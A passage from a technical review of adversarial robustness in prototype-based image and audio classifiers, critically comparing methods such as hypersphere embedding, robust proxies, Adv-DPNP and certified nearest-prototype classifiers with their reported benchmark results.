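with PRS and DRS capped at 1. The Performance Robustness Score (PRS) measures how much classification performance survives. If the attack halves the cmAP, PRS is 0.37, and if only a quarter is left, PRS is 0.05. The Deformation Robustness Score (DRS) does the same for the distance to the target, so it is low if the attack gets close to the chosen prototype. The Total Adversarial Robustness Score (TARS) is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are.

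Heinrich and colleagues compared ordinary training with two forms of adversarial training, both based on the TRADES loss and single-step attacks at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attack raises the classification loss in output-space training (AT-O) and turns the feature vectors away from their directions for clean inputs in embedding-space training (AT-E). The table gives averages over the seven test sets, so its TARS values differ slightly from those calculated from the averaged PRS and DRS.

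| Training | Score | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PRS | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| | DRS | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| | TARS | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| AT-E | PRS | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| | DRS | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | TARS | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| AT-O | PRS | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| | DRS | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
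| | TARS | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The type of training makes almost no difference at $\varepsilon=0.01$, but AT-O is clearly best at larger budgets. Its PRS of 0.52 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ corresponds to keeping roughly 60% of the clean cmAP, compared with roughly 37% after ordinary training.

Adversarial training raised mean clean cmAP in this study, from 0.38 to 0.42 with AT-O and to 0.41 with AT-E, whereas it had reduced clean performance for Hoffmann and colleagues. Clean performance probably rose here because the test recordings differ so much from the training recordings. AT-O gave its largest gain on the Amazon recordings, which differed most from their training data by the researchers' measure.

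Oddly, AT-E trains on attacks against the features but protects them less well than AT-O does. The single-step attack may be the reason. It starts from the clean spectrogram, where the distance from the clean features is zero and its gradient vanishes. Heinrich and colleagues add small random changes to the network's weights during the attack to produce a usable gradient, but that gradient depends heavily on those changes. The network may therefore have trained against fairly weak attacks.

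### A high DRS beside a low PRS

After ordinary training, the attack at $\varepsilon=0.2$ left a DRS of 0.71 but a PRS of only 0.07. It covered only about a quarter of the distance to the target prototype, so it mostly failed to create the intended match, but the cmAP still fell to roughly a quarter of its clean value.

DRS measures only the distance to one randomly chosen prototype, so a high TARS is weaker evidence of stable explanations than Heinrich and colleagues take it to be. Suppose the recording is of a wren, the randomly chosen target is a thrush prototype, and the attack makes the features match a finch prototype instead of a wren one. The distance to the thrush prototype may hardly change, in which case DRS stays close to 1 even though the explanation is now about a finch. Testing whether the explanation survived requires comparing the best-matching prototypes before and after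 the attack.

The random target also makes the test easier to pass, because a real attacker could try many prototypes and keep the one that worked best. Tramèr and colleagues similarly defeated Max-Mahalanobis centres by trying every wrong class. Hoffmann and colleagues' attack succeeded far more often, but its goal was easier because it only had to move a prototype that already matched part of the image.

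An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can ignore the prototypes and attack the classification loss directly. For the network trained with AT-O, this reduced PRS to 0.15 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and below 0.01 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. The TARS of 0.65 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ therefore measures resistance to only one attack, and attacking the classification loss defeats the same network at half that perturbation budget.

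Heinrich and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, a network with the same feature map but an ordinary final layer. Under an attack that pushed the features away from their clean directions at $\varepsilon=0.1$, both networks had a PRS of 0.00 after ordinary training. After AT-O, the PRS was 0.35 for AudioProtoPNet and 0.09 for ConvNeXt. The prototypes may therefore increase the benefit of adversarial training, though they gave no protection without it. Heinrich and colleagues trained each network five times but evaluated only the run with the lowest validation loss, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

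### Ballots and other tasks

The failures should carry over to other tasks more readily than the scores. A network is open to the kind of attack Hoffmann and colleagues used if it takes the best match over all patches and has no limit on how far its feature map stretches distances. How often the attack works will depend on the data and the training. Heinrich and colleagues warn that their gains may not transfer even to other audio tasks, such as detecting faults in machinery. Their attacks changed the spectrogram directly, and an attacker with a loudspeaker may not be able to produce the same changes.

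There is little evidence from other fields. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) attacked the explanations of a phishing-website detector whose training includes prototypes. These explanations changed less than those of LIME, a common method for explaining a trained model's predictions, but the comparison covers only two methods and one attack. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers a different threat, in which the attacker manipulates the prototypes themselves, which requires access to the network's parameters.

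In the most extensive recent test, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) trained two ProtoPNets and six other models to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They mention the hypothesis that part-prototype networks might be more robust because an attacker would have to manipulate the explanation too. That holds only if somebody checks the explanation, because an attacker who wants to change a vote count needs only the wrong classification. The test measured only the models' accuracy.

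The attacks had no access to the models' weights. Half of the 500 test images showed filled bubbles and half blank ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Under Square Attack at 16/255, the ProtoPNet built on VGG16 scored 50.0% and an ordinary VGG16 scored 49.6%. The ProtoPNet built on ResNet20 scored 33.4%, worse than always giving the same answer but better than the 0.4% of an ordinary ResNet20. Acharya and colleagues concluded that, by accuracy alone, the ProtoPNets were as vulnerable as traditional models.

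The two ProtoPNets did worse than the other six models on some attacks. When the attackers changed a single pixel, chosen with a surrogate network, the ProtoPNets' accuracy fell to 54.6% and 50.0%, while the other models classified every image correctly. One possible reason is that a ProtoPNet takes the maximum similarity over patches, so a change in one small area can activate a prototype for the wrong class.

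Acharya and colleagues then printed the attacked ballots and scanned them back in, which destroyed most of the perturbations. Both ProtoPNets then scored at least 99% under seven of the eight attacks. The eighth, a transfer attack with a limit on the total change across all pixels, reduced their scores to 68.8% and 76.0%.

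## Prototypes combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network more robust without any prototypes, so a method that combines the two has to be compared with adversarial training alone. The earlier combination with Max-Mahalanobis centres reached 43.48% under AutoAttack, but Croce and Hein had no matching network without the centres. Four other methods allow a better comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their effect on accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three. Different training settings can make two networks without prototypes differ by more than that.

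### Which features should the prototypes come from?

Su and colleagues found that adversarial training nearly aligns the clean and attacked class means of the training images, so it already does some of what prototypes are meant to do. A prototype loss can reinforce this alignment by pulling attacked features towards a prototype, but the designer must first choose which features define that prototype.

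Suppose a network has two features. Clean cats are at (1, 3) and clean dogs at (−1, −3). An attack can shift the first feature by at most 0.5 and the second by at most 4, so it can move a cat to (0.5, −1) and a dog to (−0.5, 1). The table shows how the nearest-prototype rule classifies a cat with four choices of prototype.

| Prototypes averaged from | Cat prototype | Dog prototype | Clean cat | Attacked cat |
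|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean features | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | cat | dog |
| Attacked features | (0.5, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | dog | cat |
| Both | (0.75, 1) | (−0.75, −1) | cat | dog |
| Clean features, second one set to 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | cat | cat |

Clean prototypes fail on the attacked cat because most of the distance between them lies along the feature the attacker controls. Attacked prototypes fail on the clean cat, and averaging the two sets doesn't fix the problem. Only the prototypes that ignore the second feature classify both cats correctly.

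A real network can also change its feature map during training, so pulling attacked cats towards (1, 3) may make the second feature harder to attack. If the network cannot make that change, attacked features never reach the clean prototype, and the pull interferes with minimising the rest of the loss without any benefit.

Prototypes can also serve as the weight vectors of the final layer. If the two are separate, training can bring attacked features closer to a clean prototype while the final layer uses a decision boundary that doesn't match the prototypes. Sharing the vectors removes this mismatch. But if only clean images update the shared vectors, the final layer cannot learn to rely less on an easily attacked feature. In the example, it would keep giving the second feature three times the weight of the first, and only the feature map could adapt to the attacks.

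The penalty also depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose a clean prototype is at (40, 0) and an attack shortens an image's features from (40, 0) to (20, 0). Half the squared distance to the prototype rises from 0 to 200, although the direction is the same and a final layer that compares angles gives the same answer. Scaling all vectors to length 1 avoids this unnecessary penalty, but it also confines the class scores to a narrow range, which can weaken a standard attack and make the network look more robust than it is.

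### Triplets with an attacked image

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided prototypes altogether and compared individual images. They started from the observation that an attack moves an image's features away from the true class and towards the wrong one. To counter this, they added a triplet loss to adversarial training:

$$\max\big(0,\ D(x'_a,x_p)-D(x'_a,x_n)+\alpha\big).$$

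Here $x'_a$ is an attacked image, $x_p$ is a clean image of the same class, $x_n$ is a clean image of another class, $D$ measures the angle between the features of two images, and $\alpha$ is the margin. The training loss also includes a cross-entropy term for classifying the attacked image and a small penalty that keeps the feature vectors short.

The choice of $x_n$ affected robustness. Mao and colleagues used the closest image of another class in the mini-batch. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 random starts, this gave 50.03% accuracy, compared with 45.55% for a randomly chosen $x_n$ and 45.21% for plain adversarial training. With one random start, the gap between the two choices was smaller, at 51.59% for the closest image and 49.94% for a random one. Attacks mostly push an image into the class that the network ranked second, which may be why the closest images of other classes work better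 as $x_n$.

Croce and Hein measured 47.41% for this network under AutoAttack, and 44.04% for the one published by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. Both are WideResNet-34-10s, and Mao and colleagues say they copied Madry and colleagues' training settings. The gain shrank from 4.82 points to 3.37 under this stronger test, and neither a larger network nor extra data can explain what remains. That gain is due to the whole method, including the penalty on feature length and the clean images in the triplets, which plain adversarial training doesn't use.

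Even so, 3.37 points is a modest difference between two separately trained networks. Two other WideResNet-34-10s in Croce and Hein's list reach 50.72% and 51.12%, so other changes to training can achieve more. In *Robust Proxy*, Lee and Ro (2023) later found no gain on a ResNet-18, where the triplet method and plain adversarial training both reached 47.0% under AutoAttack.

Changes in the features were small as well. For attacked images that the network misclassified, Mao and colleagues divided the distance to the wrong class's clean images by the typical distance within that class. At 8/255, the ratio was 1.053 for plain adversarial training and 1.093 with triplets. Even with triplets, the features of these attacked images were about as close to those of the wrong class's images as the latter were to one another.

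### Hypersphere embedding

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) applies the angular losses of face recognition to adversarial training. The method scales every feature vector and every final-layer weight vector to length 1, so the score for class $j$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between the image's feature vector and that class's weight vector. The weight vectors are the prototypes, and in the basic version they are trained only on attacked images. Training uses the CosFace loss, which subtracts a margin $m=0.2$ from the correct class's cosine and then multiplies every class's score by $s=15$.

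Part of their argument concerns the attacks used in training. With two classes, no added constants and ordinary vectors, the difference between the scores is

$$\|W_0-W_1\|\,\|\varphi(x)\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature vector and $W_0-W_1$. Only the cosine can change the sign of this product, and so the prediction. An attack that follows the gradient of the whole product spends some of its effort on changing the length of the features, which achieves nothing. Normalising the features removes the useless part. When Pang and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with two steps of PGD, accuracy fell to 50.37% with the usual loss and to 33.75% with normalised features in the attack. If this is where the benefit comes from, normalisation helps mainly by making adversarial training more efficient, and the arrangement of the classes matters less.

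They tested WideResNet-34-10s on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, with and without hypersphere embedding (HE). The feature attack in the table targets the network's features instead of its class scores.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With HE | TRADES | With HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.75% | 86.19% | 84.62% | 84.88% |
| PGD-20 | 53.97% | 59.36% | 56.48% | 62.02% |
| PGD-500 | 51.63% | 57.59% | 54.84% | 60.75% |
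| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 55.09% | 58.13% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

The gain is five to six points under PGD but much less consistent under the other two attacks. To rule out gradient masking, Pang and colleagues also ran PGD on the training loss, including its scale and margin. This adaptive attack lowered the accuracy of the first network with HE to 55.25% after 20 steps and 52.54% after 500, reducing its advantage over plain adversarial training to 1.28 and 0.91 points.

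The missing scale probably explains why ordinary PGD did worse. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class, 0.5 with the nearest wrong class and −0.1 with the other eight. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. Without the scale, the nearest wrong class gets only 19% of the wrong classes' total weight, so the attack pushes the image towards all nine at once. With $s=15$, the nearest wrong class gets 99.9%, so the attack concentrates on the class the image is most likely to reach.

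This also casts doubt on the ablation. Under PGD-20, normalising only the features gave 54.46%, normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, and normalising both gave 58.95%. The two kinds of normalisation could reinforce each other, but the jump could also come from a weaker attack, because the scores are confined to between −1 and 1 only when both are normalised. Running the adaptive attack on all three networks would show which explanation is right. Under the black-box SPSA attack, adversarial training gave almost the same result with HE (65.97%) as without it (65.67%).

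Under AutoAttack, a WideResNet-34-10 with HE kept 53.16% accuracy, and a WideResNet-34-20, which has twice as many channels per layer, kept 53.74%. These were good results in 2020, about nine points above Madry and colleagues' network. But Pang and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for a network trained the same way without HE, so these figures don't show how much of the nine points came from HE.

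Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, later made the matched comparison on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, HE lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.20% to 47.29% and clean accuracy from 83.78% to 80.28%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.98% to 25.73%. The researchers were testing a rival method and used the values of $s$ and $m$ that Pang and colleagues had chosen for a larger network, so HE might do better with other settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two penalties based on angles, on the grounds that existing forms of adversarial training were not designed to use angular information.

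### Robust proxies

Lee and Ro argue that ordinary class prototypes, which they call proxies, make poor targets for adversarial training. Some features help classify clean images but change easily under attack, like the second feature in the cat and dog example. A proxy taken from clean images includes these fragile features, so Lee and Ro try to construct proxies that depend little on them.

They first sort the channels of the last convolutional layer into robust and non-robust ones. To do this, they add random noise to each channel and learn how much noise it can tolerate while the network still predicts the right class. A channel counts as robust if the noise it tolerates has a larger variance than the natural variance of any channel.

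Next they look for a small change $r^k$ to the input that makes images of class $k$ harder to attack. The same change has to work for every image of the class. They choose it to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal L(x_n+r^k,k)+\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x_n+r^k,k)}{\partial z_n^{\text{nr}}}\right\|\right),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is low when the network correctly predicts class $k$, and $z_n^{\text{nr}}$ contains the non-robust channels for image $x_n$. The gradient in the second term measures how strongly those channels affect the prediction, so minimising it reduces their influence.

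To make a proxy, they pick a random training image of the class, add $r^k$ and record the features. They start from an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it with an extra loss that pulls each image's features towards its class's proxy and away from the others. They make new proxies every five epochs. The finished network classifies images without adding $r^k$.

Adding $r^k$ to CIFAR-10 test images raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under PGD-20 from 46.5% to 69.2%, even though the attack was computed on the altered images. Choosing the right $r^k$ requires knowing the image's true class, which makes this gain less surprising. Lee and Ro observe that $r^k$ contains recognisable information about its class. Adding a dog-like pattern to every dog image gives the network more evidence for "dog", which would make the image harder to attack even if the split between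 robust and non-robust channels were meaningless. A perturbation that only raised the class score would have been a useful control.

Robust proxies were applied to four forms of adversarial training, including MART, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies, and HELP, which is designed to avoid larger margins than necessary. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

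| Base method | ResNet-18 | With proxies | WideResNet-28-10 | With proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 48.9% | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| TRADES | 47.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| MART | 47.2% | 49.9% | 51.0% | 53.1% |
| HELP | 48.6% | 51.2% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The gains are between 1.5 and 2.8 points in all eight comparisons, and clean accuracy usually rises slightly too. Each comparison uses the same network design, so architecture does not explain the gains, but extra training might, because the networks with proxies were fine-tuned after adversarial training. Lee and Ro average over five checkpoints and report very small variations, but if those are five saved versions of one training run, the variations reveal little about how much separate runs would differ.

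Their ablation is the best evidence that the kind of proxy matters. On ResNet-18, using ordinary images as proxies gave 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than adversarial training alone, while robust proxies gave 48.9%. However, the results for ordinary proxies under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack match those listed for Mao and colleagues' triplet method, so the two rows may describe the same experiment. If they do, the ablation compares two losses as well as two kinds of proxy.

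Averaging the robust features of a class into one proxy gave only 47.1% in the ablation, which is harder to reconcile with the argument. If the benefit came from robust features that represent the class, an average ought to work at least as well as the features of one random image. Lee and Ro suggest that averaging may produce a different kind of representation. That is possible, but then the robustness of the features can't be the whole explanation.

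They also designed an attack that increases the influence of the non-robust channels. At a stated budget of 0.03, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 20.1% for plain adversarial training and 23.2% for the version with proxies, which they count as further evidence for proxies. But AutoAttack, with a slightly larger budget, had reduced accuracy only to about 47% and 49%. It seems far more likely that the new attack made larger changes than its budget allows than that AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the test images on a well-studied kind of network. The new attack's formula penalises the size of the change but sets no firm limit.

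### Clean prototypes shared with the final layer

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues use clean prototypes as targets for attacked features, the choice that Lee and Ro argue against. Their method, Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP), has one vector $c_j$ per class, which is both the prototype and the weight vector of the final layer. All the prototypes have length $\alpha=40$, and the score for class $j$ is

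$$\frac{\langle c_j,\varphi(x)\rangle}{\alpha}=\|\varphi(x)\|\cos\theta_j .$$

The features can have any length, but the prototypes all have the same length, so the class with the highest score is also the one with the nearest prototype. The feature margin therefore applies to the network's predictions.

The loss has three parts. The positive part is cross-entropy plus a centre loss, and applies to clean and attacked images alike:

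$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPP}}(x,y)=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{DPP}}}{2}\|\varphi(x)-c_y\|_2^2 .$$

The negative part pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, $c_j^{\text{neg}}$. For $K$ classes, with $i$ running over the coordinates,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DNP}}=-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_i\big|c_{j,i}-c^{\text{neg}}_{j,i}\big|^{1/2}.$$

The square root makes the push stronger when prototypes are close. Its slope is 0.5 where two coordinates differ by 1, and 5 where they differ by 0.01. Prototype Conformity Loss also pushed prototypes apart, but the loss could fall without limit as the prototypes grew. Here, the algorithm resets every prototype to length 40 at the start of each epoch.

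The third part, $\mathcal L_{\text{DFA}}(x,x')$, is the Kullback–Leibler term from TRADES, which compares the probabilities for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$.

For $N$ images, the total is

$$\lambda_{\text{DNP}}\mathcal L_{\text{DNP}}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathcal L_{\text{DPP}}(x_n,y_n)+\mathcal L_{\text{DPP}}(x'_n,y_n)+\lambda_{\text{DFA}}\mathcal L_{\text{DFA}}(x_n,x'_n)\Big).$$

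On CIFAR-10, Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{DPP}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{DNP}}$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_{\text{DFA}}$ to 2.

Each training step has one branch for clean images and one for attacked images. Gradients from the clean branch update both the feature map and the prototypes, while gradients from the attacked branch update only the feature map. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues argue that this keeps attacks from shifting the class centres.

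The separation is less strict in their algorithm than in their description. The printed update for the prototypes includes $\mathcal L_{\text{DFA}}$, which depends on the probabilities for attacked images. Even if the code blocks gradients through the attacked branch, those probabilities still affect the gradient through the clean branch. Attacked images also influence the prototypes indirectly by changing the feature map that produces the clean features. So the prototypes are clean only in the sense that no attacked image pulls on them directly.

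### What Adv-DPNP gained

All the networks in their comparison are ResNet-18s trained for 110 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, including those under AutoAttack. The last two columns show the angular spread of features within classes divided by the spread between classes, so a lower value means more compact and better separated classes.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Spread, clean features | Spread, attacked features |
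|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 52.75% | 48.20% | 0.351 | 0.584 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 50.77% | 47.29% | 0.782 | 1.608 |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 53.18% | 49.00% | 0.968 | 1.560 |
| MART | 79.60% | 51.94% | 48.18% | 0.390 | 0.599 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 53.68% | 49.18% | 0.292 | 0.435 |

Adv-DPNP has the highest accuracy in every test, but the margins under AutoAttack are small. It beats plain adversarial training by 0.98 points and TRADES by 0.18, which is 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 25.39% under AutoAttack, ahead of plain adversarial training (24.98%) but behind MART (25.61%) and hypersphere embedding (25.73%). Separate training runs could easily produce differences of this size, and each method has only one reported figure. The advantage over adversarial training also varies oddly with the budget. It is 0.49 points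 at 2/255, 0.50 at 4/255 and 0.19 at 6/255.

Clean accuracy improved more clearly, by 0.85 points over the next best method on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues attribute this to the prototypes learned from clean data. But Adv-DPNP also trains its feature map on clean images, whereas plain adversarial training uses only attacked ones, and this difference alone could raise clean accuracy. TRADES does use clean images, but it has no cross-entropy term on attacked ones, so comparing Adv-DPNP with it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prototypes either.

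The paper has no ablation to separate these effects. An ablation would need a version without the centre term, one without the push between prototypes and, most importantly, one in which attacked images also update the prototypes. Without that last version, the claim that it helps to update prototypes only with clean images is untested. The researchers also tuned their own method's settings but used published settings for the others, which could account for a few tenths of a point.

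Adv-DPNP's robustness is unlikely to come from gradient masking. Going from 20 to 500 PGD steps lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.33% to 52.45%, and attacking the full Adv-DPNP loss made almost no difference. More convincingly, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.5 points lower than under PGD-20, about the same gap as for plain adversarial training. AutoAttack had cut the claimed accuracy of the adversarially trained network with Max-Mahalanobis centres by 11.5 points.

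Training settings matter more than the prototypes. The ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training scored 48.20% under AutoAttack, over four points more than Madry and colleagues' much larger WideResNet-34-10. Both networks learned from PGD examples without prototypes, but Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 using later advice on settings such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and when to reduce the learning rate. Adv-DPNP scored five points more than the older network, of which at least four come from something other than the prototypes. All these scores are far below the 75.28% at the top of RobustBench, from a network trained on 300 million synthetic images.

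### Better geometry, similar robustness

Adv-DPNP changed the features much more than it changed robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between its prototypes is 94.5°, close to the 96.4° between the Max-Mahalanobis centres, which Pang and colleagues fixed in advance as a simplex. With plain adversarial training, the smallest angle between weight vectors is 64.9°. Adv-DPNP's features under attack are also more compact than those of any other method in the table.

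But the ranking by spread doesn't match the ranking by robust accuracy. TRADES has the second-highest spread for attacked features and the second-highest accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacked features of Adv-DPNP also have less than half the relative spread of the clean features under TRADES (0.435 against 0.968), yet Adv-DPNP classifies only 53.68% of attacked images correctly under PGD-20, while TRADES classifies 81.38% of clean images correctly. This suggests that compactness doesn't determine accuracy, though the comparison is only rough because the paper doesn't specify whether it measured the features on training or test images.

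Another of their measurements shows that the distance to a prototype is a poor indicator of the prediction. The measurement is the distance between a prototype and the nearest other prototype, divided by the average distance from the class's features to their prototype. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.681 for clean features and 1.615 for attacked ones. The prototypes are the same in both cases, so the attack increased the average distance to the correct prototype by only about 4%.

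The prototypes have length 40 and the angle between nearest rivals averages 95.3°, so neighbouring prototypes are about 59 apart. The clean features are then about 35 from their own prototype on average, which is more than half the distance to the nearest rival. The earlier bound on the feature margin, $D/2-\rho$, is negative at that distance, so it gives no guarantee there.

The features probably point in roughly the right direction but are much closer to the origin than the prototype is. For example, a cat image might have features at (5, 0), with the cat prototype at (40, 0) and a dog prototype 95.3° away, at about (−3.7, 39.8). An attack that moves the features to (4, 5) increases the distance to the cat prototype by 4%, from 35 to 36.4. The distance to the dog prototype is now 35.7, so the network predicts "dog". An attack can therefore cause many wrong predictions while changing the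 average distance to clean prototypes only slightly.

### Class names as fixed prototypes

Some classifiers get their prototypes from text. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, has one feature map for images and another for text. To classify a photograph, it computes a text vector for each class from a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" and uses these vectors as fixed prototypes. It picks the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the image's features.

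Fixed prototypes do not protect CLIP, because an attack can still move its image features. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore fine-tunes the image feature map on attacked images. The training pulls each attacked image's features towards the text vector of the correct class and away from the vectors of the other classes, without changing the text vectors. As in the other methods, the robustness comes from training on attacked images.

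An ordinary final layer can recognise only the classes it was trained on, but CLIP can recognise a new class from its name alone. Text prototypes therefore make it possible to extend robustness to classes for which the network never saw an attacked image. Testing the prototypes' contribution requires measuring accuracy on those new classes, because a learned final layer with the same adversarial training could work as well on the training classes.

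## Nearest-prototype classifiers with robustness certificates

A margin in feature space protects an image only if there is a limit on how much the feature map stretches distances. A classifier that compares images with its prototypes pixel by pixel has no feature map, so its margin is a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. On MNIST, such classifiers have better guarantees than some neural networks, but on CIFAR-10 they classify only about half of the clean images correctly. Adding a deep feature map raises accuracy, but the margin is then no longer a certificate. Khan and colleagues tried to restore the certificate by penalising feature maps that stretch distances. This made prototype classifiers more robust on MNIST but did not produce a certificate.

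### Generalised learning vector quantisation

Atsushi Sato and Keiji Yamada introduced generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ) in 1995. It replaces Kohonen's rule for moving prototypes with a cost function that gradient descent can minimise. Each prototype is a vector of pixel values with a fixed class label, and a class usually has many of them. Let $d^+$ be the distance from an image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The cost is the average over the training images of

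$$\mu(x)=\frac{d^+-d^-}{d^++d^-}.$$

This lies between −1 and 1, and is negative exactly when the classifier gets the image right. With $d^+=1$ and $d^-=9$, it is −0.8.

The numerator is minus twice the margin $m=(d^--d^+)/2$, so training tends to widen the margin. The denominator makes training more stable, but it also lets images with the same margin have different costs. Distances of 10 and 18 give the same margin as 1 and 9, which is 4, but a cost of only −0.29.

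### A certificate from two distances

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proves that an attacker must change a correctly classified image by at least $m$ to change its predicted class. This is the margin-divided-by-$L$ argument with $L=1$, because there is no feature map to stretch distances. The proof works for many distance measures, provided that the classifier and the attack budget use the same one. The certified accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of test images for which $d^--d^+$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$.

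The classifier has already computed both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image, took about 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, while GLVQ certified the whole test set in that time.

On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, GLVQ classified 96.34% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 79.42%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 40.65% and 20.38%. GLVQ still classified 20.46% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD attack, so only eight of the 10,000 images were classified correctly under attack but not certified. Neural networks trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take, had higher certified accuracies of 91.95% on MNIST and 32.04% on CIFAR-10.

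Even so, 20.38% is far more than the 0.28% and 0% that AutoAttack left for Prototype Conformity Loss and Max-Mahalanobis centres without adversarial training.

Working directly on pixels does not guarantee robustness, however. Saralajew and colleagues also tested robust soft learning vector quantisation, which turns the distances into probabilities and trains the prototypes with cross-entropy. It reached 98.30% clean accuracy on MNIST, higher than GLVQ, but its accuracy under PGD was 0%. Cross-entropy can be low even when images lie close to the decision boundary, whereas GLVQ's loss decreases as the difference between the two distances grows, and the certificate depends on that difference.

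The margin can also be used to filter out adversarial examples. An image with a margin greater than $\varepsilon$ cannot have been made by changing an image of another predicted class by $\varepsilon$ or less. Rejecting every image with a margin of $\varepsilon$ or less therefore catches all successful attacks of that size. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this filter also rejected about 20% of the ordinary test images.

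### Tightening the certificate

The margin can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Voráček and Hein improved the certificate in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022).

They first replaced the margin with the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes. For Euclidean distance and prototypes a distance $D$ apart, this is

$$m\cdot\frac{d^++d^-}{D}.$$

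If an image is at distance 6 from the right prototype and 7 from the wrong one, its margin is half the difference, or 0.5. If the prototypes are 5 apart, the image's true distance from the decision boundary is 1.3. Images are often far from every prototype compared with the distance between prototypes, so the margin greatly understates how robust the classifier is on them.

The second improvement uses all the prototypes of the correct class. Suppose an image is at 1 on a line, its class has prototypes at 0 and 4, and another class has one at 10. Using only the nearest correct prototype, at 0, gives a margin of 4, because the midpoint between 0 and 10 is 5. But the image stays closer to the correct prototype at 4 than to the one at 10 until it reaches 7, so an attacker must move it by 6 to change the prediction.

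Finally, they accounted for the limits on pixel values. Most of an MNIST image is black, and an attacker cannot make a black pixel darker.

On one of Voráček and Hein's own MNIST classifiers, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.39 with the original margin, 1.86 with the first two improvements and 1.96 with all three. The exact average distance to the boundary was 1.99. Computing it requires solving a small number of optimisation problems per image, which took about half a second. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% accuracy for their GLVQ classifier at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but Voráček and Hein calculated that its exact robust accuracy was 67.1%.

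The same approach can certify a Euclidean classifier against attacks measured in another norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ1 distance between the prototypes (the sum of the differences in each pixel) replaces $D$ in the formula. Suppose a two-pixel image and its own prototype are both at (0, 0), and the other prototype is at (0.6, 0.8). The Euclidean distance between the prototypes is 1, so the boundary is 0.5 from the image. Their ℓ1 distance is 1.4, so an attacker who changes both pixels equally must change each by only $1/(2\times1.4)\approx0.36$ to reach the boundary.

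### Certified results on MNIST

The new bounds are quick enough to use in training. Voráček and Hein trained prototypes to maximise the average certified radius, with a cap so that a few very safe images could not make up for many unsafe ones. They call the result a provably robust nearest-prototype classifier (PNPC). The table compares it with other MNIST classifiers at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. The last two rows are neural networks whose design limits how much they can stretch distances.

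| Classifier | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
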